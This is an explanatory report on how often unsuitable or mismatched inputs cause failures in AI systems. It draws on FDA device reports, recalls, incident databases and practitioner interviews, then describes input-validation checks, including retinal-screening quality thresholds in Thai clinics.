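Estimating how often unsuitable inputs cause failures requires many cases recorded in a similar way. Such records exist for medical devices because US law requires manufacturers to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause either. These reports go into a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience), along with reports from hospitals and some from patients.

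Researchers classified 266 MAUDE reports that the FDA received between January 2015 and October 2021 about devices that use machine learning. They attributed 82% of the reports to problems with data input and 9% to errors in the algorithm. They used "data input" in a much broader sense than input mismatch, so these figures don't show that mismatched inputs are the main danger.

### What the 82% contains

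The reviewers gave each report one main cause. The input category covers anything that went wrong while a device was acquiring data, including cases in which it acquired none:

| Main problem | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Device captured no data | 203 | 76% |
| Device captured data with errors | 15 | 6% |
| Algorithm error | 25 | 9% |
| User's settings, calibration or positioning of the patient | 11 | 4% |
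| Use against the device's instructions | 7 | 3% |
| Other | 5 | 2% |

The first two rows make up the 82%. Most of the 203 failures to capture data were mechanical. Scanner arms moved without a command, parts came loose or overheated, and machines failed to start or stopped halfway through a scan. These faults are serious, and moving machinery struck three patients. But a scanner that does not start produces no input for the algorithm, so there is no input to be mismatched with the system.

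One model of mammography machine accounted for 184 of the 266 reports. If all 184 belong in the input category, excluding them reduces the category's share from 82% to 41% (34 of 82 reports).

The 15 reports of erroneous data are much closer to input mismatch. They describe images with artefacts or missing edges, and scans in which a known lesion was barely visible. Some of the users' mistakes also fit. In one, staff miscalibrated the position of a patient's jaw by a centimetre, and the patient received too much radiation. In another, the operator of an ultrasound scanner used their own settings instead of the manufacturer's, and the scan did not reveal that a heart valve was leaking badly. Treatment was delayed and the patient later died, although nobody could establish how much the delay mattered.

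Reports of erroneous data, user mistakes and use against instructions total 33, or 12%. This is a better estimate than 82% of the share that involved a mismatch, but it is still rough. In one of the 33, a clinician gave the insulin that a device recommended without the carbohydrate it also recommended, which has nothing to do with inputs. Some of the 25 algorithm errors may also have begun with an unsuitable input that nobody recognised. The person who files a report usually sees only the result and cannot tell which step produced it.

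The reviewers also left out equipment, such as CT scanners and many blood glucose meters, that contains no machine learning but supplies data to software that does. If a meter sent a wrong reading to a separate program that used machine learning, a report about the meter would not be among the 266.

Problems with how people used a device made up only 7% of the reports, but 10 of those 18 reports described harm to a patient (56%), compared with 33 of the 248 about the device itself (13%). Reports of use problems were about four times as likely to involve harm (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 7). The interval accounts for chance but not for selective reporting. A manufacturer has to report a dangerous malfunction even if nobody is hurt, whereas a clinician who enters a wrong setting and corrects it has little reason to tell anyone. If harmless mistakes are seldom reported, the database will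 overstate how often mistakes lead to harm.

### A normal rhythm during a heart attack

Six of the seven reports of use against instructions concerned a consumer ECG device that checks for irregular rhythms. In five, someone having a heart attack used the device and received the result "normal sinus rhythm", meaning the heart was beating in its usual pattern. One person wrote that the result led them to delay seeking care and probably made the damage worse. Two others sought help anyway, another may have delayed, and it is unclear from the fifth report whether the person delayed.

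The manufacturer attributed these events to use error. It had stated in the labelling that the device does not detect heart attacks, and it pointed out that the heart's rhythm can be normal during one. A heart attack is a blockage in the heart's blood supply, whereas the device assesses the timing of the beats, so the result may have been correct in all five cases.

The reviewers answered that calling the events "use errors" dismisses the device's contribution. A cardiologist knows that a normal rhythm does not rule out a heart attack, but a consumer may not, and someone with chest pain is unlikely to be thinking about the difference. They wanted manufacturers to design for how people actually use a device as well as for the use described in the instructions.

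The reviewers have the stronger argument about prevention. The recordings were valid and the manufacturer had documented the relevant design assumption, so the remaining opportunity was when the user read the result. A warning about heart attacks beside the words "normal sinus rhythm" would reach people who had never read the label, although nobody has shown how many would act on it.

Five reports cannot show how often this happens. Nobody recorded how many people used the device during a heart attack and called an ambulance anyway. Someone who died after trusting the result cannot report it, and their relatives may not know they had used the device.

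### Other products, other problems

Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) searched the same database for *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* and found a different set of products. They linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to devices on the FDA's list of AI products. A system that identifies microbes accounted for 319 of the reports and a blood glucose monitor for 275, together 63% of the total.

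Glucose meters were also the products that the reviewers of the 266 reports excluded most often, because the meters' approval documents contained no evidence of machine learning. Which kind of AI failure is most common in MAUDE therefore depends heavily on which products a researcher counts as AI. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that the standard names for medical devices include no codes for AI, so researchers have to screen reports by hand.

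Babic and colleagues also state that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the AI reports, but this is inconsistent with their own table, where the four largest product categories contain 776 of the 943 reports, or 82%. The reports are still concentrated enough that a fault in one product, or one company's diligence in reporting, could change the overall pattern.

Most reports about the microbe system describe misidentifications. The system compares a sample's measurements with a library of known profiles, and Babic and colleagues think that many of the errors come from gaps in this library. If so, the cause resembles the closed-world assumption in image classifiers, because a system that can choose only from known microbes may misidentify an unlisted microbe as its nearest listed relative. MAUDE would record this error as a malfunction even though the laboratory had supplied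 a good sample.

The database also contains the opposite confusion, an input fault listed as a device malfunction. One user of the glucose monitor got a false result because they had inserted an expired cartridge of test strips. Both reports classified as deaths in this collection concern users of the same monitor, and there was no sign in either case that the device was involved. A researcher who counted by the database's categories would miss the expired strips and include two deaths that the monitor probably did not cause.

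The details needed to correct such errors are often missing, and more often for AI devices than for medical devices in general:

| Missing information | AI devices | All devices |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether a health professional reported it | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 22% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

The 73% may be too high. Babic and colleagues count 509 blank entries and 101 marked "No information", which together make 65% of the 943 reports. Even at 65%, most reports leave it unclear whether a trained person judged what went wrong. The missing locations also matter, because a device may work well in one hospital and fail in another with different patients or equipment, and nobody can detect that pattern in reports that omit the place.

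Some failures can never appear in reports about single patients. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that predicts an 80% chance of disease for each of 100 patients, only 30 of whom have it. No single prediction is clearly wrong, because a patient with an 80% chance of disease may still be healthy. Finding the fault requires comparing the whole group's predictions with the outcomes. The same is true of most distribution shifts, so a database of individual events will contain few of them, even if they are common.

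### What recalls add

A recall is firmer evidence than a single complaint, because it means a manufacturer or regulator has concluded that a product needs correcting. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examined 691 devices that the FDA had cleared by July 2023. Manufacturers had recalled 40 of them a total of 113 times, and 85 of the recalls (75%) involved software.

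Some of the software faults could put the wrong data in front of a person or another program. Two products could show images flipped, and a third could open a different patient's images when a clinician compared scans. A fourth included video frames it should have left out, which made its estimates wrong. If one program flips an image, the next program receives an unsuitable input, even though the first program's input was sound. Lin and colleagues give only brief examples for each product, including the one with the most recalls (27), so these faults cannot be counted.

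*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers a larger group of 903 devices. By August 2024, 43 of these (4.8%) had been recalled, a median of 458 days after approval. The researchers also searched MAUDE and manufacturers' safety notices issued in 18 European countries, and sorted the problems using international codes.

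Thirty-one devices had at least one report of a usage problem, which includes using a device in a way the manufacturer did not expect. Twelve of these (39%) had a recall, compared with 31 of the other 872 (4%). After adjusting for other characteristics, Ren and colleagues estimated that a usage problem multiplied the rate of recall by 3.3. The 95% credible interval runs from 0.97 to 10.7, so the data are compatible with anything from no effect to a very large one.

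The paper's claim that deviations in use "most often triggered recalls" goes further than its data, which show that some devices had both a usage report and a recall, but not that the first led to the second. European safety notices are announcements of corrective action, so a link between them and recalls partly follows from their definition. The analysis also reveals little about inputs, because none of the 20 problem codes it compares is specifically about input data. A bad input could be filed under usage, output, software or communication.

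Software updates make it even harder to work out which assumption failed. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026), a review of evidence about healthcare AI, cites a 2026 analysis which found that 44.9% of FDA-approved radiology AI devices had received new software versions. A new version may accept images that the old one could not handle, or the reverse. If a report names the product but not the version, readers can't tell which design assumptions applied at the time.

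### Labels inferred from news reports

Outside medicine there is usually no duty to report incidents, so researchers depend on those that journalists and others have made public. The AI Incident Database collects these, and some entries have labels for their likely technical causes. On the database's *GMF* (goals, methods and failures) page, the most common "known" cause is "generalization failure", with 68 incidents. The most common "potential" causes include "limited dataset", with 26, and "incomplete data attribute capture", with 20.

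*A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2023) describes a way to label the causes of AI incidents that does not require access to the systems. An expert reads the public reports, identifies what the system was for, and looks up earlier incidents involving systems with the same purpose. The expert uses those incidents and general technical knowledge to infer how the system probably worked and why it failed. They label a cause "known" if they consider it almost certain and "potential" if they consider it probable.

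In their worked example, a Palestinian man was arrested in Israel after Facebook's software translated his Arabic post "good morning" as "attack them". News reports mentioned that Arabic has many dialects and that translation programs often translate it poorly, so the experts chose "limited training data" and "distributional bias" as causes. Both are reasonable, but nobody outside the company had checked what the training data contained or whether the man's dialect caused the error.

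Even with little evidence, this method helps people find cases to study, such as past failures of face recognition that probably involved poor data. The labels are much less suitable for statistics. In the first batch of 41 incidents, about 12% of the database at the time, 51% of the labels were only "potential". Incidents had an average of 3.8 causes each, so the counts for different causes overlap and cannot be added up. Experts also consult earlier labels when they choose new ones, so a mistaken diagnosis can spread to similar incidents.

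None of the common labels corresponds to input mismatch. "Generalization failure" could apply to a car that meets a hazard outside its operating domain, or to one that fails on an ordinary street it was designed for. Counting mismatches would mean rereading the reports on each incident to find out what the designers had assumed, and news reports seldom include this information.

### What the people who build the systems describe

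Practitioners know about faults that never reach a regulator or a newspaper. Lewis and colleagues held 20 interviews between November 2019 and July 2020 and collected 140 examples of "ML mismatch", a broader category than input mismatch. For each example, they recorded what information people had failed to share with one another. They found 232 pieces of missing information, because one mismatch could involve several.

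Of the 232 pieces of missing information, only 8% concerned operational data, which is the data a model processes in use. Another 6% concerned training data, and 10% concerned the raw data from which engineers prepare it. The largest share, 36%, concerned the trained model, including how to test it and what its outputs mean. These percentages don't measure the share of mismatches that involved operational data.

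The study does not show that bad inputs are rare, because it counted only problems that sharing information could have prevented. It would include a problem caused by an engineer not knowing that a sensor reported in Fahrenheit, but not a sensor failure in a storm if everyone already knew that the sensor might fail. This rule suits a study of communication, but it excludes many ordinary input faults.

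The interview counts are a poor guide to importance. In a follow-up survey, all 31 respondents rated information about the format and meaning of operational data as important or very important, more respondents than for almost any other item, yet the interviews had produced only three examples of a mismatch caused by its absence. Lewis and colleagues suggest that teams often already know this data well because they built the model from it. Such faults may also go unnoticed. Some software engineers in the study received test data that contained no input errors or unfamiliar cases, so they could not have learned from their tests how the system would handle them. One data scientist said the team could not reproduce a bad prediction unless someone had kept the input that caused it.

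For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (2021), Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues interviewed 53 practitioners in India, the United States, and East and West Africa who applied AI to problems such as cancer diagnosis, road safety and poaching. Of these, 92% had experienced at least one "data cascade", a series of events in which a data problem causes growing trouble later on. About 45% had experienced two or more in a single project.

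The researchers identified four sources of cascades, and one practitioner could report several:

| Source of the cascade | Share of practitioners |
|---|---|
| Contact with a changeable physical world | 54.7% |
| Too little expertise in the field of application | 43.4% |
| Conflicting incentives among the people involved | 32.1% |
| Poor documentation between organisations | 20.8% |

The first row contains the clearest input mismatches. Models trained on clean photographs of the eye failed on images with small specks of dust. When wind and rain moved traffic cameras, the software could no longer detect violations. One practitioner warned that a drop of oil or water on a medical image could make a model mistake the blur for cancer. These cascades took the longest to appear, sometimes two or three years, and nearly always appeared after deployment.

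The same row also covers changes in the landscape, human behaviour and regulations, many of which are distribution shifts rather than mismatches. Other cascades began much earlier, while people were still collecting training data. In one, a wildlife researcher's field partners forgot to reset a GPS app, so it recorded a position every hour instead of every five minutes, which made the data useless for the model. The 92% therefore combines several different problems and is not the share of AI projects that receive unsuitable inputs.

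The figure establishes that most people in a varied group had met a serious data problem, and that few of these problems would have met the conditions for a report to a regulator. It does not measure how often such problems occur. A practitioner who encountered one dusty image in a million counts the same as one whose camera produced a bad image every ten minutes. Sambasivan and colleagues also recruited people through professional networks and asked them specifically about data quality, which would bring such experiences to mind.

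*Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) extends this to newer systems. It draws on interviews with 16 practitioners at nine organisations, held between April and June 2026. Nine of the practitioners worked on cars or other safety-critical AI. Several described faults that are hard to count because no one can see them. Different teams own the data sources, the models and the checks, so a defect can pass through several stages that each look correct before anyone notices it.

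Automatic checks do not necessarily solve this. One engineer explained that a script could not detect a road marking that someone had placed wrongly in laser-scan data, and that there was too much data for people to inspect. The team instead looked for suspicious labels by finding examples on which its own model's error was unusually large. But the model had been trained on labels of the same kind, so it could have learned the same mistakes, and a count of errors found this way would miss any such mistakes.

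The study also describes agent memory, the notes and retrieved documents that AI agents keep for later use while carrying out tasks in several steps. This kind of input hardly existed when the earlier interviews took place. One architect recalled a coding agent that behaved strangely until someone cleared its memory and reloaded the code. The bad input had built up while the agent worked and did not come from any original source file. Only three participants discussed agent memory in depth, and Gopinath and colleagues state that their counts of quotations do not indicate frequency.

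### Why nobody has a rate per use

A rate needs two numbers, the faulty inputs and all the inputs. Safety reports offer a fraction of the first and nothing about the second. The number of reports depends on four things multiplied together:

reports = uses × share with a fault × chance someone notices × chance they report it

Suppose a product has 20 reports in a year, staff notice half of the faults, and they report one in ten of those they notice. The 20 reports then correspond to 400 faults. That is 0.4% of uses if hospitals used the product 100,000 times, or 0.0004% if they used it 100 million times. MAUDE does not record the number of uses, and the chances of noticing and reporting a fault are also unknown.

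The chance that a problem is noticed and reported also depends on the kind of fault. People are likely to notice when a scanner stops, but they may not question a believable result from a slightly degraded image. In the 266 reports, failures to capture data outnumbered erroneous data by 203 to 15. If each case of erroneous data was about 7% as likely to be noticed and reported as each failure to capture data, the two problems would have been equally common (15 ÷ 203 is about 7%). There is no evidence that 7% is the right figure, but it is not extreme for silent failures.

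Safety reports and interviews seem to disagree partly because they are collected differently. The reports often describe broken machinery, while practitioners talk about missing documentation, moved cameras and data that nobody checked. Manufacturers filed 241 of the 266 reports, usually about a single event that they had to disclose within 30 days of learning of it. The practitioners were looking back over whole projects, including faults that had taken years to surface. A series of data problems that led a team to abandon its model before anyone was hurt would never appear in MAUDE.

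The safety reports and interviews also differ on who is at fault. Manufacturers often attributed an event to the user, as in the ECG reports, whereas practitioners tended to blame hurried development and a lack of reward for careful work on data. Each group described the part of the process it could see. Both also had reasons to favour their own account, since manufacturers may face legal claims over defective products and data specialists may want more recognition for their work.

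The safety reports and practitioner interviews agree more closely about equipment. Three-quarters of the practitioners whom Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed collected data with hardware such as cameras or sensors, and their most common source of trouble was contact with the physical world. Equipment failures also dominate the safety reports, although most of them left the system with no input at all. Devices that capture data are therefore a sensible place to look for faults, whatever the true rate of input problems.

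Investigators can measure a rate when they examine every use. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe a study of a language model that advised staff in 16 Kenyan clinics. Reviewers checked 1,469 consultations and found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of them, or 7.8%. This per-use rate covers the model's advice, not the information that staff had entered. Sebin and Karaman Sebin propose that incident reports should record the state of the input and, where possible, the number of uses. Recording the input's state would help investigators distinguish a bad input from a bad algorithm, and recording the number of uses would provide the denominator needed to calculate a rate.

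A hospital could also inspect a random sample of inputs before the model processes them, but it would need a large sample to detect rare faults. If staff checked 3,000 images and found no unsuitable ones, they could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 1 in 1,000. They would have to check about 300,000, again finding none, to be equally confident that the rate was below 1 in 100,000, the rate of sideways photographs in the eye-clinic example.

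## Input validation: how the checks work and what they catch

People can look at only a sample of the data that reaches a busy system, but software can apply explicit rules to every input. Cheap rules usually run first, so that a file that will not open never reaches the slower tests. The checks also have to run before any step that resizes the data, because after resizing, a photograph of a cat has the same dimensions as a chest X-ray. For the imaginary eye clinic, the sequence might look like this:

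| Check | Example of a rule | Response to a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Presence and file type | The record includes a photograph of each eye, and both files open | Ask the nurse to send the files again |
| Schema (fields, types and units) | The date of birth is a date, and the eye is "left" or "right" | Reject the record and name the faulty field |
| Range | The patient is between 18 and 110 years old | Ask for a correction, or pass a child's record to a doctor |
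| Consistency between fields | One photograph has the label "left" and the other "right" | Ask the nurse to check the labels |
| Freshness and source | The photograph dates from today's visit and comes from an approved camera | Reject it and fetch the right one |
| Signal quality | The blood vessels are visible and the picture is not too dark | Retake it, then pass it to a specialist |
| Batch statistics | This week's photographs are about as bright as the training photographs | Alert an engineer |

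Checks on freshness and source catch data that is valid in form but comes from the wrong time or place. The simulated electricity figures in CSET's fictional power failure would have passed most type and range checks, because simulated data is meant to resemble real data. Checking a label that marked each record as "live" or "simulated" would have stopped them. Timestamps also help, but a thermometer stuck at 21 degrees may keep sending that value with a new timestamp. Engineers can catch this by also checking that the readings change.

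### What to do with an input that fails

Software can reject a faulty input, repair it, ask for it again or pass it to a person. Repair is the most convenient response, but it is safe only if the fault has one possible correction. Software can turn a photograph upright if the file records that the camera was on its side, but it cannot recover a blood pressure that nobody measured. Engineers commonly fill such gaps with a default value, and *Deequ data quality validation for machine learning pipelines* warns that a poorly chosen default can change a model's predictions unexpectedly. If a nurse skipped the measurement because the patient was collapsing, filling in the clinic's average would make a very sick patient look healthy. A separate field that marks the value as missing preserves the fact that it was not measured, but the model can use that field only if the training data had it too.

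Asking for the input again works only while the source is still available. A nurse can retake a photograph while the patient is in the chair, but a hospital cannot repeat last year's scan. Passing the case to a person is more flexible but more expensive. *Planning for Mistakes*, a textbook chapter on building systems around unreliable models, notes that people who see too many prompts start dismissing them without thinking. It also describes a compromise in which the system keeps running with reduced capability. A driverless train that loses its laser sensor could continue on cameras alone, moving more slowly and staying farther from obstacles.

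### Two unit errors

Some countries measure blood glucose in millimoles per litre (mmol/L) and others in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). One mmol/L is about 18 mg/dL, so an ordinary reading of 5.5 mmol/L is about 99 mg/dL. If someone types 5.5 into a field that expects mg/dL, the record will show almost no sugar in the patient's blood. A range check that accepts only values from 20 to 600 mg/dL will reject the entry.

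The same rule fails when the patient is seriously ill. A reading of 25 mmol/L, or 450 mg/dL, is dangerously high. Typed into the mg/dL field, it becomes 25 mg/dL, which is dangerously low but within the permitted range. A program that advised on treatment might then recommend sugar for someone who needs insulin. Any number from 20 to about 33 could be a genuine reading in either unit, so a range rule that accepts all genuine readings cannot show which unit was meant. It is better for the meter to send the unit with the number. The schema can then require a unit, and converting the reading is a safe repair.

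Weight is harder to check because the plausible adult ranges in pounds and kilograms largely overlap. If a weight of 150 lb (68 kg) is entered as 150 kg, the number is still plausible unless it is compared with the patient's height. One way to compare them is body mass index (BMI), which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. For someone 1.70 m tall, 68 kg gives a BMI of 23.5, whereas 150 kg gives 52. A rule based on BMI can flag the 150 kg entry, but it would also flag correct entries for people who do have a BMI of 52.

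Suppose that among 1,000 patients, two have a BMI above 50, and four others appear to because staff entered their weights in pounds instead of kilograms. A rule that flags any BMI above 50 would raise six alerts, four of them for entry errors. If the software divided all six weights by 2.2, it would correct four records and corrupt two. A drug dose based on weight would then be less than half of what those two patients needed. It is safer to ask the nurse to read the scale again or to compare the entry with the weight from the last visit.

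The rule also misses errors for lighter patients. Someone of the same height who weighs 110 lb (50 kg) would have a recorded BMI of 38 if staff entered the weight as 110 kg. That BMI is high but common enough for most rules to accept, and a dose based on the entered weight would be more than double the right one.

### Schemas drafted from data

Writing rules for a few fields is easy, but a large system may have thousands, and many data sources come without a schema. Google's data-validation system therefore drafts a schema by summarising each field in an initial batch of data and proposing rules that the batch satisfies. An engineer then reviews and edits the rules. When later data breaks a rule, the engineer repairs the data or, if the change is legitimate, updates the schema.

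The rules cover a field's type (whole number, decimal or raw text), the minimum share of examples that must contain it, how many values each example may hold, and which values are allowed. Two related fields, such as the apps a user has installed and the apps they have used, can share one list of values. The schema can also record what a field's values mean when the type doesn't make it clear, for example that the text "TRUE" or "FALSE" stands for yes or no. Engineers can mark a field as experimental, in production or for debugging only, because a missing value matters more in some fields than in others.

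Drafting a schema automatically from existing data saves typing, but somebody still has to decide which patterns in that data are requirements. If every patient in the first batch was between 40 and 80, an age range taken from that batch would exclude a healthy 35-year-old. If the batch contained false zeros like those in the Allegheny County child-welfare tool, the drafted schema would allow them in later data too.

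### Comparing training data with live data

The most direct way to find training-serving skew is to take the same raw example, prepare it with the training code and with the live code, and compare the results field by field. Apart from rounding, any difference points to a fault. This requires an identifier that links the two versions of each example. Without one, engineers can compare how often each value occurs in the two sets of data. A simple measure is the largest change in any value's share:

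d = maximum of |p_i − q_i| over all values i

Here p_i is the share of value i in the training data, q_i is its share in live data, and d is the largest difference between the two shares for any value. Suppose a field records how people use an app, and the training data contains "FreeTrial" in 50% of examples, "FullVersion" in 30% and "UpgradeOffer" in 20%. If the live code writes the same words in lower case, software treats them as new values. The share of "FreeTrial" falls from 50% to zero, so d is 0.5. If the capitalization stayed the same and the shares moved to 52%, 29% and 19%, d would be 0.02. A limit of 0.1 on d would flag the lower-case fault but not the ordinary variation.

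A Google team that used machine learning to collect customer feedback inside apps had almost exactly this fault. The validation system reported that the live data had extra fields, and that one field in the training data often held unexpected text. The serious problem was a field whose live values had never appeared in training. Its training values mixed upper and lower case within words, whereas its live values were all lower case. Separate programs had prepared the two sets of data, which is a typical cause of such faults. The engineers converted the training values to lower case, and the model measurably improved. When another team was moving to a new machine-learning platform, validation showed that many training examples lacked some fields, which led the team to a bug in the program that generated the data.

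These cases are illustrations chosen by Google's engineers, so they show what the checks can find but not how often alerts are false. If a system tests 1,000 fields a day and each sound field has a 1% chance of raising an alert, engineers will receive about ten false alerts a day. In *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning*, Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) describe a method for reducing false alerts, which they tried at a large technology company. Its precision, the share of alerts that pointed to a real problem, averaged 2.1 times that of an earlier method. How much that gain helps depends on the earlier method's precision. An increase from 40% to 84% would make most alerts worth investigating, but after an increase from 10% to 21%, about four in five alerts would still be false.

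Comparing batches can reveal faults that no single record shows. Suppose 60% of families normally have a zero in a field that counts past events. If a broken query returns zero for everyone, each record still looks ordinary, but the share of zeros jumps to 100%. This comparison would miss a false zero in one family's record. Comparing batches of patient data would also raise an alert during an epidemic, when the patients really have changed, so flagged batches should be investigated rather than automatically rejected.

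### Eye screening in Thailand

A check can work as its designers intended and still cause trouble. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics in Thailand that were testing a Google system for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that damages the retina and can cause blindness if it isn't treated early. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, Thailand had about 4.5 million patients with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists, or one for every 22,500 patients.

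Before the trial, nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere. Beede and colleagues found that nurses typically emailed normal-looking images in batches covering several weeks, and the results came back one to two weeks later. Some nurses sent abnormal-looking images by instant message, but an answer still usually took days. Most nurses felt able to recognise the disease but did not know how to judge its severity. They hoped the system would improve their own readings, and several wanted it to support their assessments in front of doctors, who, one nurse said, "don't believe us."

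Google's system was supposed to give a result in less than ten minutes, with an accuracy above 90%. Its designers had trained it on high-quality scans and set it to reject images below a quality threshold. The nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. If it had rejected exactly a fifth, and each patient had one image of each eye, between 20% and 40% of patients would have had at least one image rejected, depending on how often both of a patient's images failed. Successful retakes would lower that figure.

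Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, explains that blurs and dark areas can hide parts of the eye that the system needs for a definite result. Lighting varied from clinic to clinic. Cameras also vary, and *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras* lists seven models in Thailand's national screening programme, with resolutions from 2 to 18 megapixels. The designers had assumed a standard of photography that the clinics could not reliably meet, so the rejections were not simply software errors.

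The original study plan referred every patient with an ungradable image to an eye specialist. These patients had to go to another clinic on another day, which was hard for those who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Nurses were frustrated when the system rejected an image in which they saw no sign of disease, and they sometimes spent time retaking or editing it.

Slow internet connections added to the delay. Each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*. At that speed, a clinic uploading two images per patient, one at a time, could screen at most 20 to 30 patients an hour. One nurse described screening only ten patients in the first two hours, although people had been waiting since six in the morning.

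The nurses' frustration does not prove that the refused images were good enough to read. Nurses differed in how well they could read photographs, and an image with no visible disease may be too poor to show it. To find out whether the threshold was too strict, researchers would need to know how accurately the system would have read the refused images and what later examinations of those patients found.

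The researchers changed the process so that when the system refused an image as ungradable, eye specialists reviewed it together with the patient's medical records before anyone decided on a referral. Beede says this avoided unnecessary travel, missed work and anxiety. The threshold could stay where it was because a refusal now caused patients less trouble. When the system accepted an image, nurses could identify a positive case at once and refer the patient sooner. With the system, one nurse screened 1,000 patients on her own.

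### How many images do other programmes lose?

Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, tested such a system at nine primary care sites in Thailand between December 2018 and March 2020. The system detected 91.4% of patients with sight-threatening disease, compared with 84.8% for the regional retina specialists who checked the same images. Of the 7,651 patients analysed, 31.5% were referred, but that figure combines referrals for eye disease, ungradable images and poor eyesight. *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*, a 2026 review in Retinal Physician, reports that the system refused 8% to 39% of images in this study.

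People also find some photographs unreadable. *Instant automatic diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy* (2019) reports that ophthalmologists in a French network of 40 screening centres judged an average of 9.84% of images ungradable. By contrast, *Evaluation of the degree of agreement in the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy* describes a study in which both ophthalmologists and an AI system assessed 1,996 images and found only four ungradable.

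| Setting | Who judged the images | Share ungradable |
|---|---|---|
| 11 Thai clinics | Google's system | More than 20% |
| Nine Thai primary care sites | AI system | 8–39% |
| French screening network | Ophthalmologists | 9.84% |
| Study with one camera and fixed lighting | Ophthalmologists and an AI system | 0.2% |

These figures come from different patients, cameras and definitions, so they can't be used to rank the systems by strictness. The last study used one type of camera under identical lighting, which is probably a large part of why its figure is low. Better photography may therefore save more images from rejection than a looser threshold would.

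*Implementation of artificial intelligence in healthcare in Aotearoa New Zealand* (Dobson, Jin and Whittaker, 2026) describes a more recent pilot that had similar trouble. The project brought mobile cameras to seven primary care practices and trained lay health workers to use them. The AI could not use inexact images, and patients might then have to return for another session. The early weeks were "highly stressful for all involved", and the workers needed several weeks of on-site help before they felt confident positioning patients. A measure of the model's accuracy would not include the stress, the on-site help or any repeat sessions.

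### Setting a quality threshold

A quality check needs a definition of a good image. *Evaluation of an Artificial Intelligence System for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, a study in Chinese community health centres, used a written one. The image had to cover a field of at least 50 degrees, with the centre of vision near the middle, and an observer had to be able to identify 90% of the blood vessels. The image could not be too bright or too dark, or contain shadows or reflections that interfered with reading. The rule about blood vessels made an exception for bleeding and other signs of the disease, so that severe disease would not count as poor image quality.

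That exception matters because serious eye disease can itself make a picture unreadable. In the study that lost only four images, cataracts, which cloud the lens, made all four unreadable. Retaking such a picture will not help, and the patient probably needs a specialist, whereas a dim picture of a healthy eye only needs to be retaken in better light. A check that reports why an image failed, rather than just "ungradable", lets the nurse choose the right response without guessing.

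Software can sometimes tell a bad photograph from a good photograph of diseased tissue. The American Academy of Ophthalmology describes a learned system that rates the quality of optic nerve photographs. It rated them accurately even when disease had blurred the nerve, although its developers had expected it to mistake these for bad photographs.

Other checks score each image and reject those below a cut-off. *Standardized evaluation of diabetic retinopathy using artificial intelligence* shows how much judgement goes into choosing the cut-off. One retinal specialist sorted 58 images by quality, and the researchers compared the results with the software's scores, which ran from 0 to 100. A cut-off of about 79 gave the best balance between keeping good images and excluding bad ones. A cut-off of 88 let very few bad images through, and the researchers then decided to accept only scores above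 90. This was reasonable for a study of the link between eye disease and liver disease, where rejecting a usable image means losing some data, but in a clinic it could mean that a patient loses a day's work.

The effect on patients depends on what happens after a refusal. Let r be the share of diseased patients whose images the system refuses, s the share of cases it detects in the images it accepts, and a the chance that a refused patient reaches a specialist and gets a diagnosis. The share of all cases found is

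(1 − r) × s + r × a

Suppose r is 20% and s is 91.4%, as in the larger Thai study. If every refused patient gets a diagnosis, the programme finds 93% of cases. If only half do, it finds 83%. Without the quality check, the programme would find 85% if the system detected 60% of the cases in the poor images. In this example, the quality check helps find more disease only if more than 60% of refused patients with the disease get a diagnosis. The calculation leaves out false alarms, which the system would probably raise more often on poor images.

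A hospital can estimate how often input checks will reject cases before those rejections affect patients. Google Research's *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* describes a trial at 12 breast-screening sites in London, where researchers passed mammograms to an AI system without letting it affect care. The trial included automatic checks on whether each case was eligible for the system. A silent trial like this can measure how many inputs a rule excludes, but not how nurses and patients will respond to rejections.

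It is also unclear whether software judges image quality better than busy people do. In *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy* (2022), a comment on the larger Thai study, Yuan and Lee list greater objectivity in decisions about ungradable images among the benefits that are "implied but unproven". Google's model is still in use, however, and the company reports that the model has supported more than 600,000 screenings worldwide.

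### Checks for language-model applications

An application built on a language model can use many of the same rules. It can confirm that every attachment opened, and count the images that loaded rather than the files the user selected. It can refuse an image that is entirely black. It can check whether the server returned an error before adding a web page to the model's source material. That check would probably have stopped the news digest from reporting an imaginary crisis at Hugging Face. The application can also measure a conversation's length and warn the user before the earliest instructions drop out of the model's context.

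Missing information is harder to detect in free text, but designers can catch some of it with a presence check. A pharmacy's AI assistant could require a customer's age and current medicines before answering a question about dosage. The same rule would be a nuisance for someone asking when the shop closes, so the application first has to classify the question.

Checking whether an image suits a question usually takes another model. *Planning for Mistakes* points out that an input check can be a fixed rule or a separate model, and that a second model helps most when its errors are largely independent of the first one's. In the tests of vision-language models, asking the same model to classify an image before answering sharply reduced how often it accepted unsuitable images. But a model that mistakes one kind of scan for another during the check may well repeat the mistake when it answers.

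### Assumptions missing from the rules

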